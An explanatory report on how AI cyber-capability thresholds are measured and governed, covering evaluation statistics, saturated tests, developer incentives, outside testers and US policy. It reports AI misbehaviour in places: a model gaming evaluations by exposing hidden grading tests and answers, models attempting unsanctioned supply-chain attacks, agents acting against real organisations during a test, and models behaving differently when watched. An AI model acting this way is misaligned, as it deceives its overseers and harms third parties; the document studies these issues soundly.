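A threshold might require a model to complete The Last Ones in at least half of its attempts. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview, at 3 of 10, appears to be below that threshold, and the second, at 6 of 10, appears to be above it. But both intervals include 50 percent, so neither result establishes which side of the threshold the checkpoint is on. The results also don't establish that the second checkpoint was better at this range. If both were equally good and had 9 successes between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37 percent of the time. The second checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is a further reason to think it was stronger.

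More attempts would narrow the interval, but slowly. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, it would still run from about 50 to 70 percent. The computing cost need not be prohibitive. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 100 runs would cost about $17,000, not counting staff and equipment.

A threshold based on whether a model can do something at all is much easier to test than one based on how often it succeeds, because one genuine success is enough to show that the model has crossed it. Failure is harder to interpret. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35 percent of the time, and a patient attacker could keep trying. OpenAI's wording for High and Critical leaves open which kind of threshold the company means.

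These intervals account only for chance, so they would be just as narrow if a range was badly designed. Zero Energy's 12 successes in 12 attempts all came from a network with the same router error.

### How testers' choices move the score

An unchanged model's score also depends on elicitation, meaning how much help and computing power testers give it. For example, GPT-5.5 always completed all but one of the long tasks within 2.5 million tokens, and it completed the remaining one on every attempt when AISI removed the limit.

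The effect is larger on ranges. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, 40 times its limit for the time-horizon tasks. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million, and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Under the time-horizon limit, AISI would have stopped that run after about 3 percent of those tokens and probably recorded a failure.

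AISI keeps the token limit low because, without it, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit also makes models from different years comparable, but the resulting horizon understates what a model could do for someone willing to pay for more tokens. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit probably hides part of the progress between them. The horizon is therefore useful for tracking a trend, but it can't be used to show that a model is below a threshold.

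Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, passes it the results of each action and prompts it to continue. AISI used a simple scaffold for its time horizons, which lowered the scores further. Testers also choose whether to leave the model's safeguards on. AISI turned them off for Zero Energy to measure what the models could do. With safeguards on, it would have measured what an ordinary customer could get them to do, and a low score might only have meant that the models refused.

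A model's score also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a model solves a task in 30 percent of its attempts. Its average score is 30 percent, but the chance that it solves the task at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, uses both rules in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The paper gives an average success rate of 59 percent on one collection of tests, and reports that the model solved 20 of 22 tasks in another collection "at least once".

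A threshold can account for all this only if it states a budget. Few do, though Magic's policy mentions $1 million of computing power. At $168 a run, that would pay for almost 6,000 runs on Zero Energy, compared with the 12 that AISI made with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Tests also have to be repeated when a model changes. Both checkpoints of Mythos Preview had the same name, but only the later one completed Cooling Tower. A developer that tested the first checkpoint and released the second would have relied on an out-of-date result.

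### What a saturated test can still show

Premise 3 holds that tests stop distinguishing between systems as the systems improve. This has happened to some tests. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent (Goryachev, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark*), so a better model than Astra could not score higher.

A model that gets a perfect score on a test has at least the ability needed for the test's hardest tasks. If a capability threshold is at or below that level, the model has crossed it, and it doesn't matter that the test can't measure by how much. If the threshold is higher, a perfect score doesn't show whether the model has crossed it.

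A saturated test can still show that a model has crossed a capability threshold if the test includes tasks at least that hard. Suppose a developer promised extra safeguards for any model that could reliably do cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours. Mythos Preview's results on AISI's time-horizon tasks would trigger that promise, even though the test was saturated. If the promise applied to 40-hour tasks, AISI's tasks could not show whether the model had crossed the threshold, because the longest takes 12 hours.

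So a saturated test can show that a model has reached a low threshold, but it can't confirm that the model is still below a higher one. Premise 3 is right about the second use, which matters a great deal to a developer that wants to release a model without the next level's safeguards. It is wrong about the first use, which defenders of fixed thresholds mainly care about.

The calculation assumes that ability is a single quantity, and Irregular's results suggest that this is too simple. The company's FrontierCyber tests use real software and hardware and have four levels of difficulty:

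| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard tasks than on the Medium ones. Tasks that people consider harder are evidently not always harder for a model, so success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the levels below it. OpenAI also judged Astra Critical even though it solved none of the Elite tasks, which shows that failing a test's hardest tasks doesn't by itself determine a model's rating.

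A test may also measure the wrong ability, whether or not it is saturated. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw and tests whether it can develop a working exploit. OpenAI's first Critical condition also requires the model to find unknown flaws, and a perfect ExploitBench score would not show that it can. ExploitBench has just 20 flaws, according to Fortune (2026), and Astra's score did not reflect the two unknown flaws it found while working on them.

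Time and cost can still distinguish models when success rates no longer do. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed every full run on Zero Energy, but the newer model took about a third of the time and cost about 60 percent less. Evaluators could use such figures to apply a cost-based threshold, like Magic's tenfold cost reduction for an expert attacker, long after every model had begun to succeed.

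A developer can also decide in advance to tighten its controls whenever a result is unclear, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. If a developer always did this, saturation would trigger the threshold too early instead of too late. Some models would then get safeguards they didn't need, and defenders who could have used those models safely would have to wait for them.

### Whether harder tests can keep up

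The obvious response to saturation is to build harder tests, as AISI has done since 2023. It started by asking chatbots questions, then moved to puzzles and later to cyber ranges. Its recent tests have quickly become too easy.

| Test | Last known to be out of reach | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level puzzles | Before April 2025 | 73 percent success by April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Before April 2026 | 3 of 10 in April, then 6 of 10 by May |
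| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | 3 of 10 by May |
| Zero Energy | Never, for the best model AISI tried | Success in every completed run at first use |

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. CursDeGuvernare adds that AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year and that progress still exceeded them.

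The time needed to build a range makes it harder to keep the test difficult. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they slightly more than double during the five months of construction. To keep the range difficult for a further year, its designers would need tasks about 12 times as long as the best models could manage when construction began. Under the earlier estimate of 8 months, they would have needed tasks only about four times as long. A team that relied on the slower rate could therefore have built a range that was much too easy.

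The success rate on a very hard test may not show that models are getting close to passing it. On Zero Energy, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. A developer that wants to prepare its safeguards before a model crosses a threshold needs a test that models can partly pass. The step counts on The Last Ones measured this partial progress, but a range without a planned route has no equivalent list of steps to count.

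The table may give too bleak a picture, because tests usually make news only when they are solved. FrontierCyber still had plenty of room for higher scores when Irregular tested Astra. Testers can also ask models to look for new flaws in widely used software, a task with no maximum score. But developers fix the flaws a model finds, so the next model faces a different task and the two results are hard to compare.

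AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of Zero Energy and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. It has also said it will add live monitoring and incident response to its ranges. Human or automated defenders would make a range more realistic, and AISI could improve them without building a new network each time. However, a model's score would then depend on how good the defenders were that year. If AISI kept upgrading them, the range would measure the balance between attack and defence and could no longer show whether a model had reached a level fixed in 2025.

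## When the developer measures its own model

AISI's scores don't trigger any safeguards by themselves. Under a frontier safety framework, the developer decides whether its model has crossed a threshold and how much weight to give outside results. The objection in Premise 4 is that the developer has a stake in the answer. That stake matters more because a capability rating, unlike a count of the bits in a key, depends on a series of choices that two honest testers can make differently.

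### The choices behind a rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release, describes the choices OpenAI made.

| Choice | What OpenAI did when it tested Astra |
|---|---|
| Tests | Retired the puzzles it had used to assess High, because they were saturated, and adopted four public benchmarks |
| Elicitation | Gave Astra web access, up to 64 helper agents and more than a day to break into a browser |
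| Model version | Included a version without refusals in its hardest biology tests |
| Scoring rule | Gave full credit for an ExploitBench task if any of five attempts succeeded |
| Pass mark | Set numerical marks for biology tests and described none for cyber tests |
| Publication | Withheld the names of the products Astra broke into |

How a developer scores refusals can decide whether its model passes a test. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with a pass mark of 80 percent, the experts' consensus score. Astra scored 63 percent, but it had refused to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 percent, and OpenAI treated Astra as above the mark. This rule keeps testers from mistaking a refusal for ignorance, but it also credits the model with answers it may not have known.

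Cyber tests involve similar decisions. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 software. The 20 flaws that Fortune mentioned belong to a newer version of the benchmark, which OpenAI built. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from memory instead. OpenAI warns that exposure to old flaws during training may have inflated Astra's perfect score. On ExploitGym, another benchmark, an AI judge must confirm that the model used the intended flaw, so using a different one would have counted as a failure.

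Astra would have failed OpenAI's browser test if the test had stopped after a day. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version of the browser that lacked some of the protections in the public release. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version.

OpenAI acknowledges that pass marks for its newest biology tests are hard to set. It calls the current marks preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. For cyber, OpenAI considered benchmark scores and expert assessments together. Outsiders therefore can't tell which results would have left Astra below Critical.

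### One model, three time horizons

A scoring rule can change the result even when the tester has no stake in it. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

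| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

When a model cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, although breaking into the grading system is some evidence of the relevant skill if the threshold concerns hacking. Leaving such attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

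The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every 4.2 months, as METR's earlier results implied, that gap equals about 19 months of progress. If a framework set its threshold at 50 hours, the standard method would put GPT-5.6 Sol and its whole 95 percent interval below the threshold, while the other two estimates would put the model above it. The intervals can't show which result is right, because each is calculated under one scoring rule and leaves out the uncertainty about which rule to use.

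METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the model did not reach even the High level in that category, but METR's post supports only the weaker claim that it did not reach Critical.

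An independent evaluator has no stake in the result but can still choose the method. METR addressed this by publishing all three results. If a developer published only the first result, readers would see a fairly precise number and have no reason to suspect that another reasonable rule gave a much higher one.

### Why key length is easier to check

Exporters also classify many of their own encryption products, but a customer, competitor or official who has the product can usually check the key length quickly and without the exporter's help.

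Checking a capability rating takes much more:

- Access: ordinary Astra customers get a version that refuses many hacking requests, so their tests would mostly measure its safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version with the restrictions removed and access to the model's full written reasoning.
- Skill: testers need to build hard tasks, give the model suitable tools and recognise cheating.
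- Money: a single run may be cheap, but AISI spent five months building Zero Energy before it could begin.

Open-weight models solve the access problem, since anyone can download and modify them, but testers still need the skill and the money.

An exporter can show that an encryption key is exactly 56 bits long, but a developer can't show in the same way that its model lacks an ability, because better tools or more time might reveal it. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

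Outsiders can check a claim that a model is above a threshold more easily than a claim that it is below. A developer that says its model can break into a browser could let a trusted expert watch it do so. To show that the model can't, the developer has only a record of failed attempts, and the developer decided how much effort to put into them.

### Incentives to understate and overstate

A developer saves money when its model is rated below a threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, paid for more monitoring and withheld the model's strongest cyber functions from most customers. With a lower rating, it could have avoided some of this. The temptation to underrate a model is probably strongest when the model is close to the threshold, because small choices about testing could then decide the rating.

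A developer also has reasons to overstate its model's capabilities. A high rating attracts publicity and makes the model look worth buying to security companies. It can justify offering a restricted product, such as GPT-6 Cyber, to vetted customers. The developer may also prefer a rating that is too high because it expects more blame for a disaster than for a delay.

Restricted access doesn't prove that a model is far ahead of freely available ones. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report based on WIRED's coverage, describes tests by the evaluation company Vals on simulated corporate networks. A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, met about 81 percent of the objectives, and an open-weight model from DeepSeek met 73 percent.

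OpenAI may have rated Astra as Critical out of honesty, caution or a wish for attention, and the rating gives little evidence of which. For a safety framework, understating a model's ability is a more serious risk than overstating it, because people may use a dangerous model without the right safeguards and outsiders will find the mistake harder to detect. Overstatement places unnecessary restrictions on customers, but outsiders can ask to see the evidence.

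### "Cannot rule out" and the burden of proof

A framework can reduce a developer's incentive to understate its model's capabilities by treating the model as Critical unless tests give good reason to think it hasn't reached that level, rather than only when tests show that it has. OpenAI used something close to this rule on 7 August, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra.

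The second rule makes weak testing less attractive because careless testing leaves the doubt in place, and the company then has to add safeguards or test properly. Under the first rule, a company that tests carelessly may find nothing and carry on as before.

How much doubt should be enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Let q be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, given the test results. Let M be the cost of missing a real crossing and F the cost of a false alarm. Treating the model as having crossed has the lower expected cost when:

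q × M > (1 − q) × F, or q > F / (F + M)

The developer should act once q exceeds 10 percent if a miss would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, or 1 percent if it would be 99 times as harmful. OpenAI has not said what probability it had in mind. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would cover any probability above zero and so would apply to almost every advanced model. In practice, OpenAI decides when the remaining doubt is small enough to ignore.

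Reducing that doubt takes many tests. If a model succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time, a tester needs 59 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Even 59 failures would be evidence only about the tools, time and task the tester chose.

The cautious rule causes more false alarms. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution because the model passed three of four tests. Two of those three may be saturated, and OpenAI says later laboratory studies could change the conclusion. If they do, researchers will have worked under unnecessary restrictions.

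OpenAI was unsure of the cyber rating for 25 days before settling on Critical, so by its own evidence the August warning was not a false alarm. But OpenAI also warned that Astra's monitors might slow, pause or stop customers' legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks that seem unrelated to hacking. A mistaken Critical rating would cause the same interruptions without the benefit.

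Precautionary ratings can also make a label less informative. OpenAI often writes that it is "treating" a model as High, wording that covers both models confirmed to have the capability and models for which it hasn't been ruled out. If developers reported the two cases separately, outsiders could see how often later evidence confirmed a suspected capability.

### What the frameworks commit developers to

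A framework could also limit a developer's freedom by fixing its tests, scoring rules and pass marks in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most frameworks do little of this. The researchers, at SaferAI, graded 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 percent meant a framework did not mention a criterion's subject, and 100 percent meant it met the highest standard.

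Anthropic scored 34 percent overall and OpenAI 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8 percent. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54 percent, so most developers could improve a lot by copying their competitors' best practices.

Several of the lowest scores concern measurement:

| Commitment | Result across the 12 frameworks |
|---|---|
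| State capability thresholds in numbers | Eight scored 10 percent or less |
| State in numbers how well safeguards against misuse must work | None scored above 10 percent |
| Let outsiders vet or help design the test methods | None scored above 25 percent |
| Let outside testers publish their findings without interference | All scored 0 percent |

Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI with a numerical threshold for AI self-improvement: achieving a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's cyber thresholds have no comparable number. Most developers instead use vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift". A developer using such a threshold can choose its pass mark after seeing the results, and outsiders may be unable to show that it broke a rule.

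Some thresholds became less precise over time. Google DeepMind dropped two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks and adopted a single, vaguer definition instead. xAI included specific thresholds in a draft framework, then removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. xAI may have had another reason for removing them, but the timing shows why a developer should explain such a change.

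The study measures written commitments, so a company with good practices and a short framework could score badly. It doesn't assess whether a threshold is at the right level. The researchers had to make judgement calls, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Meta scored 21 percent in this study but 5 percent in another assessment, partly because the other assessment considered more than the frameworks. The finding about missing numbers is more reliable than the rankings, since readers can check it against the frameworks' wording.

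### What outside testers found about Astra

OpenAI did not rely only on its own staff. Three of the outside evaluations in Astra's system card show how much outsiders checked:

| Tester | What it examined | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking ability | No successful attacks on fully hardened targets |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Biological knowledge and tasks | It tested versions from before the release |
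| UK AISI | How easily people can monitor Astra's reasoning | It had limited time and could not finish tests in which Astra acted as an agent |

Irregular confirmed that Astra was a large advance: it solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But both of OpenAI's conditions for Critical refer to hardened targets, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. For example, Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript software, but Irregular had turned off the sandbox that would normally contain the attack.

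At the time of the rating, the evidence that Astra could attack hardened targets came mainly from OpenAI's own experts, who had watched it break into a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the product names and technical details, since some users might not yet have installed the fixes, but without them other experts couldn't check the most important evidence.

In December, three months after OpenAI released Astra, AISI's results on Zero Energy extended the evidence to a hardened network, though the network was simulated and had no human defenders. Help Net Security adds that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The results are therefore more useful for checking OpenAI's thresholds than for checking Microsoft's or Amazon's, which depend largely on that help.

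Another outside result conflicts with OpenAI's account of how Astra behaves. OpenAI ran tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did. But on 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach victims by tampering with software or services they depend on. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

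Both results can be correct because the tests were different. OpenAI had already revised its system card on 9 September to warn that finding no failures in its own tests did not establish that Astra was reliable elsewhere. AISI's finding concerns what Astra tends to do, so it doesn't contradict the Critical rating, but it weakens the evidence of good behaviour that OpenAI used as part of its case for releasing the model.

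### Who can check a threshold finding

Proposals for outside scrutiny differ in what they would let outsiders check.

| Arrangement | What it can check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | The model's ability, using their own tests | They need developers' help to test most models before release |
| Testers working with a developer | The abilities the developer lets them test | The contract may restrict what they publish |
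| Embedded evaluators | Potentially both the ability and the decision | The developer agrees to the terms |
| European Commission | The model, under the EU AI Act | The Act does not use developers' own thresholds |
| California's SB 53 | Whether a developer published and followed its framework | The framework may be vague |
| White House accord | Companies' internal controls, through outside auditors | It is voluntary |

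Government institutes can run the same tests on different companies' models. For example, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found the OpenAI and Anthropic models about equally capable. Institutes can also examine models whose developers have published little. NIST reported that British and American government testers released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026.

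But outside testing also carries risks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber test on 28 July. Some of the AI agents, which had open internet access, had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could not resume most of its testing until around 1 October. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical during the pause.

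The American government's tests of AI models' hacking ability are voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Moving the measurement to a government doesn't automatically separate setting the standard from judging which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director does both for the classified federal standard. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, assess the models while agencies keep the final decision.

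Testers who work with a developer may get better access but less freedom to publish. METR signed a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR advised readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

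Embedded evaluators would work inside a company and could see how it trains and uses its models before release. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. According to METR, outsiders who receive only a finished model can't tell whether training has made it behave better or taught it to evade monitoring. Embedded evaluators could also see which tests a developer ran but left out of its report. They would need a right to publish their disagreements, which none of the 12 frameworks in the SaferAI study guaranteed.

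European law gives regulators stronger access to the model itself. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, request access to them and appoint independent experts. The Commission would be checking for systemic risk or a breach of the Act, but its tests could also produce evidence about a developer's conclusion on whether its model has crossed a threshold.

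California's SB 53 is mainly about process. According to Stelling and colleagues, it requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework says only that a model must not give "meaningful" help to attackers, a company can defend a wide range of ratings as compliant. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, yearly outside reviews had a similar limit. They covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had completed its tests without checking whether they were hard enough.

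The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that leading technology companies had signed the White House accord, which calls for outside auditors. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but an auditor could still find that a company had skipped a required test or ignored its own procedure. The auditor would need to test the model to confirm the model's rating.

Once most users have installed fixes for the flaws Astra found, OpenAI could make the evidence for its rating easier to check by publishing the details and letting outside experts repeat the attacks with the same tools and time limits. This would help verify a rating above a threshold, but for a model rated below one, outsiders would have no successful attack to repeat and would need to run new tests themselves.

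## How the US government has drawn the line for AI models

Between January 2025 and June 2026, the US government tried three ways of deciding which AI models need special treatment. The Biden administration published a limit on the computing power used in training. The Trump administration dropped that limit and later ordered a classified test of hacking ability. Ten days after that order, it restricted two of Anthropic's models by letter, without stating a threshold.

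### A limit on training operations

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It added AI model weights to the US export control list under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, including operations in later rounds of training.

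Exporters would have needed a licence to send model weights to any country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that companies based in 18 partner countries, such as Japan and Germany, could have received weights under a licence exception if they stored them securely. BIS would normally have refused licences for exports to everyone else.

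BIS wanted to keep advanced models from people who might use them for weapons of mass destruction, mass surveillance or "powerful offensive cyber operations". It chose a count of computational operations as a reasonable proxy for a model's overall performance, though the count doesn't directly measure any of these abilities.

The limit was about double what developers had used to train the most advanced models at the time. Mondaq (2025) reports that BIS believed no existing model had reached it, but expected some to do so soon. BIS therefore meant the limit to apply to the next generation of models.

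The entry had two important exclusions. One was for published weights, because the export regulations do not cover published software or technology. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked* quotes BIS as saying that the best open-weight models were "currently less powerful" than the best closed ones. BIS could therefore exempt open-weight models and still control the most capable systems.

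The entry also left out any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that this let the limit "float upwards" from 10²⁶ operations. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have been free to export, because foreign buyers could download something better.

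To use this exclusion, a developer had to compare its model with the best open one. The developer could classify the model itself, relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from two government bodies, or ask BIS to decide. A developer above the published number, 10²⁶, also had to estimate C, which a model's specification doesn't include.

BIS never enforced the entry. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the whole rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Companies would have had to start complying two days later. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the entry stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a BIS rule formally removing it took effect.

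A new administration thought the computing limit in ECCN 4E091 would stifle innovation and abandoned it before any developer had to obey it. The history of ECCN 4E091 therefore doesn't show that a computing limit becomes outdated in practice.

BIS still uses computing thresholds for hardware. Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides more than 12 million units of remote processing performance to companies based in China and certain other countries. That is about 760 high-end chips from early 2025, by Perkins Coie's conversion rate. Running at full speed on 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The government no longer counts the operations used to train a model, but it still limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent to train one.

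### How fast a computing limit drifts

Training methods improve, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same ability. Suppose the number falls by a factor of k each year. After t years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations takes:

10²⁶ / kᵗ

This equals 10²⁵ when kᵗ = 10, so t = log 10 / log k. If k is 3, it takes 2.1 years for 10²⁵ operations to do what 10²⁶ did. If k is 6, it takes about 1.3 years.

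| Date | Operations needed if k = 3 | Operations needed if k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| January 2026 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| January 2027 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| January 2028 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the faster rate, a developer could have matched the least capable controlled model with a tenth of the computing power by April 2026, and BIS would have had no control over the new model. To keep covering models of the same capability, BIS would have had to lower the limit every year. With hardware, officials usually raise limits so that products that have become ordinary are no longer controlled. Lowering a limit is likely to meet more resistance because it brings in companies that were previously exempt.

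The largest training runs have also grown. In early 2025, they needed only to double to reach 10²⁶, after which the limit would have covered every new leading model. A fixed computing limit can therefore stop distinguishing between the largest models while missing smaller ones that have become as capable as those it was written for.

The exclusion for published models would have opened another gap. According to Perkins Coie and ArentFox Schiff, a developer could have added up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations of its own training to an open-weight model, or 25 percent if that was more, without coming under the control. (Mondaq's summary gives lower figures.) The 2.5 × 10²⁵ allowance is a quarter of 10²⁶, so improvements in training would have made it as productive as a full 10²⁶-operation run in about 15 months at the slower rate, or nine months at the faster one, even without counting what the open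 model contributed.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) adds that developers can plan a training run to stay just under a limit, or use later training that needs few operations but changes what the model can do. BIS counted later training towards the total, but training that needs few operations hardly raises it. The count also leaves out the computing power people use to run a model, which greatly affected the scores on AISI's cyber ranges.

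Critics had raised the basic problem before BIS wrote the entry. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, responded to an earlier BIS plan to make developers report large training runs. It called for thresholds based on performance instead, which officials would update as models changed. De Mooy, like Koessler and colleagues, would use a computing limit only as a first screen.

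The EU's limit of 10²⁵ operations works more like such a screen. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the figure to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough, and the developer of a model above the figure can argue that it does not pose such a risk. The American entry had no comparable provision for very capable models trained with few operations.

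### The classified test

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. In it, he gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models, and he told them to decide the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the agency that protects civilian government networks.

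This threshold is defined by hacking ability, so it doesn't drift as a computing limit does when training becomes more efficient. If a developer reaches the same ability with a tenth of the operations, the model still qualifies. But the threshold covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The order also provides for a voluntary framework, under which a developer can do three things:

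- ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- help the government choose those partners, who receive the model early to protect critical infrastructure

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. De Mooy objects that nobody has explained when the period starts, what would justify extending it, or what happens when it ends. She proposes that the developer then be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

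The order is meant to give defenders a head start. It sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. When a model crosses the threshold, selected defenders get it before everyone else, whereas export controls are meant to keep a product away from dangerous users.

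Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. He also told the agencies to "develop and maintain" the testing process, without requiring them to announce changes. They could raise or lower the threshold as models and defences improve, and nobody outside the process can tell whether it is fixed.

### The unpublished framework

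The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, an official confirmed this to reporters but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

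In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had shown it to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The organisations argued that this entrenched the biggest companies, because they could prepare for the review while their rivals had not seen its terms.

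The government and developers also don't have to reveal what a review found, or even that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted Astra only because Sam Altman mentioned it, calling the process "productive". He did not say whether Astra qualified as a covered frontier model, so outsiders can't compare the federal threshold with OpenAI's Critical level.

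The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. He also asks whether participating developers may still share their models with foreign governments. The answer could affect the UK's AISI, which produced much of the public evidence about what these models can do.

After finishing the framework, the government announced other arrangements for overseeing AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord that six companies signed on 29 September. The president also created an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 3 December, the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI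 accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies will hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments sets a capability threshold.

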